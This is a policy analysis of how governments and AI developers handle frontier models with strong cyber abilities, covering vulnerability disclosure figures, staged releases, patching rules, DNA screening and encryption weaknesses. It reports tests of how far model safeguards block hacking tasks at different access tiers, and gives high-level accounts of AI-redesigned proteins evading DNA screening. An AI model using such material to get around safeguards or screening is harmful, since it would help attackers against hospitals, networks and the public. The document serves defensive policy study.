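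The open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes its progress. The model first flags a possible flaw. A security firm then tries to reproduce it, rates its severity again and checks whether a fix already exists. If the flaw is real and new, the firm or Anthropic privately reports it to the software's maintainers, who then have to design a fix.

Checking, reporting and repairing flaws all take human effort, and fewer flaws get through each step. By 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 (14%).

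| Date of figures | Software | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | Partners' own | more than 10,000 serious flaws | no total given |
| 22 May 2026 | Open source | 6,202 flaws that the model rated serious | 75 of the 530 reported |
| 6 October 2026 | Partners' own, April to July | at least 129,000 verified flaws of any severity | no total reported |
| 2 November 2026 | Open source | 37,966 possible flaws of any severity | 217 |

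Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of repairs in May. The software industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some repairs. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and a few had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched, that the data looked odd and that Anthropic expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's results with two Claude models count against that claim, though they don't compare Mythos with models from other companies.

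Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. It tries to make up for the missing details with a public ledger of hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. Changing a single letter of a document produces a different hash. Anthropic publishes the hash of each report early and the report itself once the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the finding when it said it did. This stops Anthropic from inventing discoveries later, but until a report is published, outsiders can't use its hash to judge whether the finding is important.

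### Seven months of repairs

By November, the 90-day explanation was becoming less convincing. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity pointed out that Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed, which he called "a staggering failure".

Dividing one number by the other gives 0.6%, but this understates the share of flaws fixed. According to Anthropic's (2026) glossary, the larger number includes every flaw the model suspected, before anyone had checked it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger listed 4,866 flaws as reported to maintainers and 217 of them, about 4%, as fixed.

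Many reports were also recent, because Anthropic had added well over half of the ledger's public entries in the previous eight weeks. Yet the number of fixes rose by only 15 in those weeks, when maintainers should have been finishing fixes for reports from the spring and summer. Garrity traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, and developers usually publish such records with a fix, so the ledger is probably missing some fixes. Even twice the official number would be small.

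Garrity was less convincing about duplicates, which jumped from 2 to 1,670 in the same period. He took them as evidence that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a flaw that the company's own search found twice. The jump suggests that Anthropic sorted its findings poorly, which is a nuisance for maintainers but doesn't show that others found the flaws first.

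Sorting real flaws from false ones was getting harder because the model reported them faster than people could check them. In October Anthropic said that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It had also sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them, and it launched a scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to settle the other nine. His experience shows how much work unreviewed reports can make for a volunteer. It does not disprove Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real, because that figure covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed.

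Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities, which Garrity considers a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally be a sign of success, because attackers have less use for a flaw that developers have already repaired.

Glasswing seems to have worked best for organisations that own their code and employ people to repair it. Mozilla fixed more vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox than the ledger records for all the open-source projects together. Business customers using a less capable public model, Claude Opus 4.7, repaired over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Giving open-source projects a better model early did little good without people to handle the reports, because finding flaws was no longer what held those projects back.

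### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview, while OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the government asked. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected that it might have to release it in stages. It had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

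The request came from two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the one that advises the president on science. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. On 24 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

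Two days later, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Quartz reported that some would get the model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, and that Altman had told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI put it more mildly in public, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent names and officials gave feedback. On the same day, the government let some American companies use a withdrawn Anthropic model again, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026) in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

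Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and it widened the preview worldwide in the meantime. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported the same date. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release after more testing by CAISI. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

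The limited release lasted 13 days, which was too short a head start for defenders to achieve much. Anthropic had found that serious flaws in open-source software took two weeks to repair on average. A partner that found one on the first day and repaired it at that speed would have finished the day after the public launch, and its users would still have had to install the repair.

The delay gave testers more time. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions, and planned to have people spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had already spent several weeks on similar work. OpenAI might have continued that work without the government's request. In its account of the final talks, Axios mentions no flaw that CAISI found and no change that OpenAI made as a result.

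GPT-5.6 may also have been less dangerous than officials feared. In OpenAI's tests on Firefox and Chrome, it developed the beginnings of an attack but not a working one. Months later, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range. Officials couldn't have known the second result in June, and a short delay was a modest precaution if they really were unsure. The delay would be easier to defend if they had said afterwards what they learned from it.

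The release also followed the sequence that section 3(b) of the executive order envisages, though the agencies had not yet finished the framework. Officials had access to the model for about a month, partners used it for 13 days, and then the public got it.

### Later models

The case-by-case approvals continued after GPT-5.6. In mid-July two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) interpreted this in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* as the administration taking control of the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House again said it did not approve releases, according to the CNBC report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

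There seems to be no public account of how the order's review worked for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2. So it is unclear whether the NSA director found either to be a covered frontier model, how long officials had them, or whether anyone asked for changes. In September a senior official told Politico that reviewing new models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as Stan reported. If so, officials reviewed both models, but the remark does not cover the results.

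TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists 9 November as the date Anthropic released the model to approved security and life-science organisations. The company released Fable 5.2, the public version, on the same day. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards for cyber and biology that Mythos lacks. Approved organisations could therefore use Mythos for work that Fable refused, though they got no head start on the public. Their advantage lasts only as long as Fable's safeguards hold.

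Anthropic's verification programme, which has replaced Glasswing, shows how large that advantage can be. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. The Hacker News reported a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 at different levels of access:

- An ordinary user could not get past the first request on any task.
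- With Defense Access, for work such as analysing malicious software, the safeguards blocked 46 tasks.
- With Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on a client's own systems, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards at all.

Glasswing's members moved to a third tier, Specialized Access, which has the fewest safeguards. A vetting mistake, especially in the upper two tiers, could give an attacker nearly everything the safeguards block.

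According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), government cyber defenders could use Mythos 5.2 from 30 November in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for sensitive American government work. Approved companies had received the model three weeks earlier. Intelligence agencies may get access first, but the officials who protect ordinary government networks do not always get it before private companies.

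### Allied governments

British and American hospitals may well run the same software, so a fix by an American partner can protect both. Allied governments still want their own access because they have systems that no American company will check and would rather judge the danger themselves than rely on the US government's assessment.

Executive Order 14409 does not mention allies. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the framework, and in October Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments as an open question. The only clear decision on allied access had been the Commerce Department's June order, which barred all foreigners, including allies, from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

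Europe's access is hard to establish because Anthropic did not name the foreign organisations that joined Glasswing in June. *AI Found 10,000 Critical Bugs. Most Still Aren't Fixed* (2026), a page on a personal website, states that they included ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. But the page also gives the total number of partners as 150, when Anthropic had added 150 to the original 50, so its claim about ENISA needs better evidence.

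Britain might learn about a dangerous model without having access to it. The United States shares secret intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance, and the NSA could warn these partners about a new model's hacking ability. Such a briefing would help the National Cyber Security Centre advise British companies. But AISI would need access to the model itself to look for ways around the model's safeguards.

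The White House's September request for American agencies to test new models first therefore mattered in practice. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations, and said it was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad.

The American position has some merit. The companies are American, and each extra organisation with access to an unreleased model is another place from which the model's findings could leak. If a model has found a flaw in a system that only the US government uses, letting Americans repair it first harms nobody else.

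Most serious flaws are in software that both countries use, though, and the British testers were useful to the Americans. AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. If it had tested the models only after a month-long American review, the developer would have had less time to fix the weaknesses. Stan notes that Bloomberg considers AISI the best-funded government AI body in the world, so the White House was asking companies to withhold their models from a very capable free tester. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so the request did not keep Britain from testing every new American model.

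### Objections to the way partners are chosen

Critics complain most often that the government has published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS repeated. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a pattern of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Without criteria, a company the government rejects cannot show that it qualified, and Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worry it would have nowhere to appeal.

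On paper, companies take part voluntarily, and the order itself rules out compulsory licensing. OpenAI also called its own decision voluntary, but made it weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market. The Center for American Progress describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". That seems fair for GPT-5.6, but less clearly so for later models, because the terms that developers accepted are unknown.

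The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on an organisation's function. An organisation might qualify, for example, by maintaining software that many hospitals use. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly suggests keeping the hacking tests secret but publishing a basic rule so that developers know whether to expect a review. Anthropic has already explained publicly that it chose Glasswing partners by how many people an attack could harm, and nobody has suggested that this explanation helped attackers.

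Anthropic's selection method favours large organisations. A rural hospital or a small water company is too small to meet a standard of 100 million people. Even with about 200 partners, Glasswing reached only a tiny fraction of the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will need the most advanced tools.

Small utilities mostly buy their software, so they benefit when a supplier on the list fixes its products. They still have weaknesses that a supplier cannot see, such as an old password or a control system that someone connected to the internet by mistake. The executive order also requires CISA to help them get tools, which can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". Many of them would get little use from a model without someone to run it and act on the results.

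Favouritism would also be a risk if officials let developers choose who gets early access. CNBC noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major business customers in their early releases. A security company with a new model can sell better protection than a rival without one, and JPMorganChase could check its systems months before a smaller bank. Official approval could correct for this, but it also allows the administration to reward its friends. Published criteria and a public list of partners would make either kind of favouritism easier to spot. Attackers could also use the list to find people with access, so officials might reasonably publish it only after general release.

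Giving more organizations early access also makes leaks more likely. The risk is smaller when partners use the model on the developer's servers, because someone who steals a partner's password gets access that the developer can cut off, not a copy of the model. The thief could still use the model until someone noticed. The government's review may carry a different risk if its high-security environments hold copies of the model, which the developer could not disable remotely.

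OpenAI objected to making the process for GPT-5.6 the "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about defenders is sound. Twenty companies is a small group to protect a country's networks, and everyone else lost 13 days they could have spent looking for flaws.

Any staged release has that drawback, but it can be justified if the early users maintain software that everyone else depends on and have time to repair it. GPT-5.6's partners had too little time. Glasswing's partners had about three months before GPT-5.6, a model with similar abilities, went on general sale, and those with their own engineers used the time well.

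## Repairing and protecting systems before a model's abilities spread

Governments can also prepare by repairing the systems that someone might use a model to attack, which they can do without controlling the model itself. These repairs work equally well whether an attacker stole the model, downloaded it or paid for access. But repairs take weeks or months, so their value depends on how many people finish them before attackers have a comparable model.

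### From a flaw to an installed repair

Suppose a model finds an error in a free program that opens compressed images. Someone has to confirm that the error is real and that an outsider could exploit it. The volunteer who maintains the program then writes a fix, checks that it breaks nothing else and publishes a new version. Few people install such a program directly, so the new version protects hardly anyone yet. The companies that build the program into their products, such as an operating system or a hospital scanner, each have to notice the new version, test it and send it to customers. Finally, a hospital technician has to take the scanner out of use to install the update.

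Glasswing's partners found flaws far faster than volunteers could repair them, and the later steps are also slow. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), tracing which products depend on a flawed component is hard, and some custom-built industrial systems cannot be patched. Their operators have to lower the risk in other ways, such as by disconnecting the equipment from the internet.

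Publishing a repair also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. In March 2026 the security firm Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. When attackers have a week's lead, a hospital gains little by installing patches faster. Defenders have to find the flaw earlier, which is the best argument for giving them a new model first.

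As defenders find more flaws, everyone else has to install more updates. Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record for one month, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

### What the executive order has delivered

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 covers these repairs and gave agencies until 2 July to do most of the work. CISA acted first and on 10 June issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which civilian federal agencies must follow. CISA (2026) justified the directive partly by warning that AI may shorten the time defenders have between a patch's release and the first attacks.

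Under the directive, an agency asks of each flaw whether outsiders can reach the machine from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and whether the attack would give them control of the system. If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to install the repair and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. The agency has longer to repair flaws that meet fewer of these criteria.

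Prioritizing the most urgent repairs could save a lot of work. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency only 1% of flaws needed repair within three days, while 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. British figures are similar. Researchers catalogued more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, and CISA listed about 400 of them, or about 1%, as newly exploited, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. However, the share may be so low partly because few people had the skill to build an attack. If cheap models supply that skill, many more flaws may become urgent.

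Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to come up often. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies had 180 days to get ready, until 7 December 2026, so the first real evidence of whether they can meet the deadlines will come after that.

The clearinghouse opened in mid-July, about two weeks late, under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it with CISA and the defence department. Researchers and companies report flaws through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, called the platform the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse, according to The Record. Software then removes duplicate reports, checks whether the flaws are real and ranks them by danger. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which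 has handled such reports for decades, pass the important ones to whoever can repair the software. The government also wants to get finished repairs to the operators of power stations, banks and other essential services.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that checking and sorting reports before they reach maintainers would be valuable if the government did it well. This screening would have spared Glasswing's volunteers much trouble. Officials also know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they can tell a maintainer with 50 reports which flaw to repair first.

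Moussouris doubts that the government has paid for enough analysts, and thinks reports could wait weeks or months for review. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Even with more staff, Gold Eagle would receive reports of only a small fraction of flaws, because taking part is voluntary and most researchers will still report straight to the developer. The reports it collects will attract spies, who could steal the details of many unrepaired flaws in one break-in.

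Companies may also hesitate for legal reasons. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley advised clients that their main protection against lawsuits over shared information came from a 2015 law that would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Critics in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* pointed out that coordination cannot supply the engineers or the planned downtime that organisations need to install repairs.

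Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Corridor, argues that a new body is unnecessary because Congress had already given this work to CISA. He wants the administration to rehire the agency's staff and rebuild its relationships with infrastructure operators. The administration had frozen many of those partnerships and ended an important mechanism for working with industry. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that CISA was not on the task force, and that experts thought its absence could hurt the group's work with infrastructure operators.

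Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities depend most on those relationships. The Federal Register text directs CISA to "facilitate access" to security tools for them, which could mean a web page or a free service with staff. The order provides no new money, and neither CISA nor the Treasury appears to have published how many small organisations have received tools. So far the federal effort has done most for federal agencies, which already had security teams. California announced its own AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August, covering state systems and critical infrastructure.

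### British guidance and the response to Mythos in finance

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned British organisations on 1 May 2026 to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of updates to fix flaws that AI had found. SQ Magazine (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote the warning, and that the NCSC reissued its guidance on managing vulnerabilities the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Whitehouse advised organisations to start with equipment that faces the internet and work inwards.

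The guidance recommends installing updates by default, except on safety-critical systems, where a faulty update could hurt someone. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC does not think patching is enough. It wants suppliers to adopt safer designs, such as programming languages that prevent common memory errors and CHERI, a processor technology that stops a program from using memory it isn't authorized to access. These designs remove whole classes of flaws, including many that nobody has found yet, but suppliers would have to rewrite old code or install new chips, which takes years.

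Governments can do more than advise banks, because regulators have power over them. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the governor of the Bank of England asked the company to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international group of central banks, finance ministries and regulators. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), Anthropic agreed to describe weaknesses the model had found in the financial system's defences. The briefing could help countries whose banks had no access to Mythos.

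On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement. According to the FCA's text, current frontier models have greater cyber ability than a skilled practitioner and are much faster and cheaper. In Regulation Tomorrow's (2026) summary, the authorities expect firms to be able to protect their systems, detect intruders, and contain and respond to attacks, even when AI makes those attacks faster and more disruptive.

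The statement added no new requirements, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reads it as a signal of how the FCA will apply its existing rules. That gives it more force than the NCSC's guidance. A bank that took months to install an urgent security fix would now find it harder to persuade its regulator that it had acted reasonably. New York's financial regulator similarly recommended that firms review whether their schedules for installing fixes are still fast enough.

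### Screening DNA orders

The closest biological equivalent to protecting a computer network is controlling the materials an attacker needs. Someone who wanted to make a virus with a model's help would probably have to buy DNA from a company that makes it to order. Before filling an order, the company can compare the requested sequence with a database of dangerous viruses and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. This screening works even if the attacker uses an open-weight model with no safeguards.

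Screening orders for synthetic DNA works only if nearly every supplier does it properly. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen both orders and customers, but a determined buyer can look for a company outside the group. Even careful screening has gaps. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to buy disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The fragments were harmless on their own, and the experiment is better evidence about the suppliers' checks than about whether a novice could have made a virus.

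The US government has tried to use its spending to raise screening standards. In April 2024 the White House science office published rules under which federally funded scientists would buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline.

AI can also help an attacker get past the screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer, changing the sequences while trying to preserve what the proteins do. Existing screening software missed many of the new versions. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.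 The fix was much like repairing a software flaw, and it went fairly quickly because few organisations make the screening software.

Most other biological defences take much longer. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. That was a record, and making and giving the doses then took many more months. More computing power can help design a vaccine, but it cannot make volunteers' immune systems respond sooner in a trial. Other defences, such as stocks of masks, better ventilation and laboratories that look for new viruses in sewage, require equipment and trained people.

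A head start of three to six months is therefore useful for updating screening software but too short for most other biological defences. Governments have to pay for those defences before they know which model, if any, will make them necessary. A 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no large benefit to novices from AI, which suggests there may still have been time to build the defences, at least when the models in the trial were new.

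### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption protects almost everything people send over the internet, and much of it depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. One widely used system, RSA, relies on multiplying prime numbers. It is easy to work out that 61 × 53 = 3,233. Finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer, and when the primes are hundreds of digits long, no published method can do it in any practical time. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different calculation that is also easy to do but hard to reverse.

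A large enough quantum computer could reverse both calculations. NIST therefore published standards for replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, in August 2024. The most important standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in that many dimensions.

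In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used every day online while testing models they had not yet released. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies have not named the algorithms, described their methods or said when they made the discoveries.

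The public first heard of the new threat on 2 December, when the NSA told those who run or supply the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency attributed the threat to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A 1 January deadline under the NSA's existing rules was already close (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency also urged "crypto-agility", or building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it.

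Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice that night. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that the government had briefed his company and that the matter was urgent. He advised people to assume the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which many banks use. Both can be right, since Prince was describing what to replace and a weakness can fall well short of a complete break.

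The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from a US briefing, then confirmed that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC saw no immediate threat. The briefing let it advise British organisations with some authority, although there is no sign that British testers had access to the models.

These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results that Anthropic published on 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning. Three of its four papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes how a quantum computer could attack certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break NIST's new standards, though the group expects others to improve the method. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

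Anthropic's papers came at an unfortunate time because they concerned the mathematics behind the new standards, while the secret weaknesses were in older cryptography. Anyone who confused the two could conclude that the new standards were broken and delay switching to them, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger. On the day of its advisory, the NSA issued a separate statement with CISA and the White House cyber office saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin's price fell sharply, while shares in security companies rose sharply.

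Telling the government first gave the NSA time to protect important systems and prepare its advice. Withholding the method also made sense, because a published attack would have reached criminals long before most organisations could switch. But the secrecy may not last long, because two companies made similar discoveries independently and a third, possibly in another country, could do the same. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the joint statement cites, argued that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding such weaknesses.

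Replacing cryptography takes longer than updating a program. A bank's website can use a new algorithm only with customers whose browsers also support it, and old payment terminals may not support any new algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the replacement to take them several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for their critical systems. Few hospitals or water companies could do it that quickly.

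Switching also does nothing for messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years an organisation needs to switch, and *z* the years until an adversary can break the old encryption. The organisation has a problem if:

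*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, the hospital needs three years to switch to new encryption, and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption in six. The secrecy period and the switching time add up to thirteen years, well over six. An adversary who records a patient's file today can read it from the sixth year, four years before it stops being sensitive. A file sent just before the switch is finished will be exposed for seven years while still sensitive. Switching faster would protect files sent later, but not the file recorded today.

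### How long a head start needs to be

For ordinary software flaws, simple arithmetic shows how much protection a given number of days buys. Suppose a repair is ready, and every 30 days people install it on half the machines that still need it. After *t* days, the share of machines still exposed is:

(1/2)^(*t*/30)

That gives 50% after 30 days, 25% after 60 and about 6% after 120.

Real organisations make repairs faster at first and then stall. Qualys, a company that sells software for tracking repairs, supplied more than a billion anonymous records for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts "instances", each meaning one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 35% of instances were still unrepaired 28 days after CISA listed the flaw as exploited, compared with 27% a year earlier. About 9% had no prospect of repair in the near term.

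To fit a curve to those figures, suppose that the 9% stay open throughout and that the other 91% halve every *h* days:

0.09 + 0.91 × (1/2)^(28/*h*) = 0.35, which gives *h* ≈ 15.5 days

| Days since the start | Still exposed if half the remainder is patched every 30 days | Still exposed on the curve fitted to 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 33% |
| 60 | 25% | 15% |
| 90 | 13% | 11% |
| 120 | 6% | 9% |
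| 180 | 2% | 9% |

The fitted curve is better for about 100 days. After that, the assumed rate becomes too optimistic, because it implies that the number of exposed machines falls towards zero. The 9% in Abbasi's data was about 47 million instances.

Even these figures may overstate how well defenders are doing. They cover flaws that CISA had publicly listed as exploited, which organisations have strong reason to repair first. They also count individual machines, so a company that repairs 950 of its 1,000 computers does well in Abbasi's count, even though an attacker needs only one of the other 50. Verizon looked at full repairs and found that organisations completed them for just 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%, while the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days, as CyberScoop reported. According to Computer Weekly, 60% to 70% of listed flaws are still open a week after detection,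 and an AI-built attack can arrive well before then.

Staff closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of instances linked to CISA's list had grown almost eightfold in four years. Qualys has a commercial interest in concluding that only automation can keep up, but its data do make it hard to believe that people working by hand will absorb another large increase.

How much time defenders have depends on how quickly attackers get a comparable model. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber. In December, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one. Raschka used scores for general ability, so both estimates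 can be correct. But Epoch AI's estimate also predates the November release of the weights for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka found to be the best open-weight model.

Suppose defenders get a new model and find a flaw on the first day. Confirming the flaw takes a week, and repairing it takes two more, the average repair time Anthropic found for serious flaws in open-source software. People start installing the repair on day 21. On the fitted curve, 13% of machines are still exposed if open-weight models catch up after three months, on day 90, and 9% if they take six and a half months.

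Three and a half extra months make little difference for a flaw that someone repairs promptly. They matter much more for unrepaired flaws, because every machine with such a flaw stays exposed. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported still had no recorded fix after seven months. Governments would probably gain more from paying people to confirm and repair flaws during the head start than from extending it by a few weeks.

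A closed model could also end defenders' head start early, as the general release of GPT-5.6 may have done for Glasswing's partners. GPT-5.6's safeguards blocked some misuse, but an attacker who got around them would not have had to wait for an open-weight model. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* quotes Australia's signals intelligence agency warning that it is "no longer safe" to assume hostile actors will lag by many months. The agency said researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries. That is a weaker result than discovering the flaws, since a researcher who already knows about a flaw also knows which code to examine.

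### Open-weight, stolen and foreign models

The White House's framework exempts open-weight models from review and explicitly does not restrict them after release, according to Axios. Early notice is most valuable for these models because nobody can recall them once they are released. The only remedy is to repair systems beforehand, and defenders would at least learn from a 30-day review which repairs are most urgent.

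The exclusion has probably made little difference so far. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them for review by an American intelligence agency. Raschka estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier, so officials had already been able to examine stronger closed models. The exclusion would matter much more if an American company published the weights of a model that matched the best closed ones.

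Testing bodies can examine a foreign model after release, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Sometimes they can start shortly before the weights are published, because the developer first offers the model through its own service. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights 12 days later, on 4 November. That is enough time to run tests and issue a warning, but hardly enough to repair systems.

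Before anyone could download the model, Moonshot also tried to make it less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one still made more than four-fifths of the improvement it would have made without the removal.

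Hacking ability may come mostly from general coding skill, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview, which would explain the small effect. A developer cannot remove that skill without spoiling the product. Removing data might work better in biology, where a dangerous step can depend on specialised facts that few customers need. Removing data still has an advantage over refusals and filters, because a user cannot simply switch it off. Someone with the weights would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which a government could do but a criminal gang might not manage.

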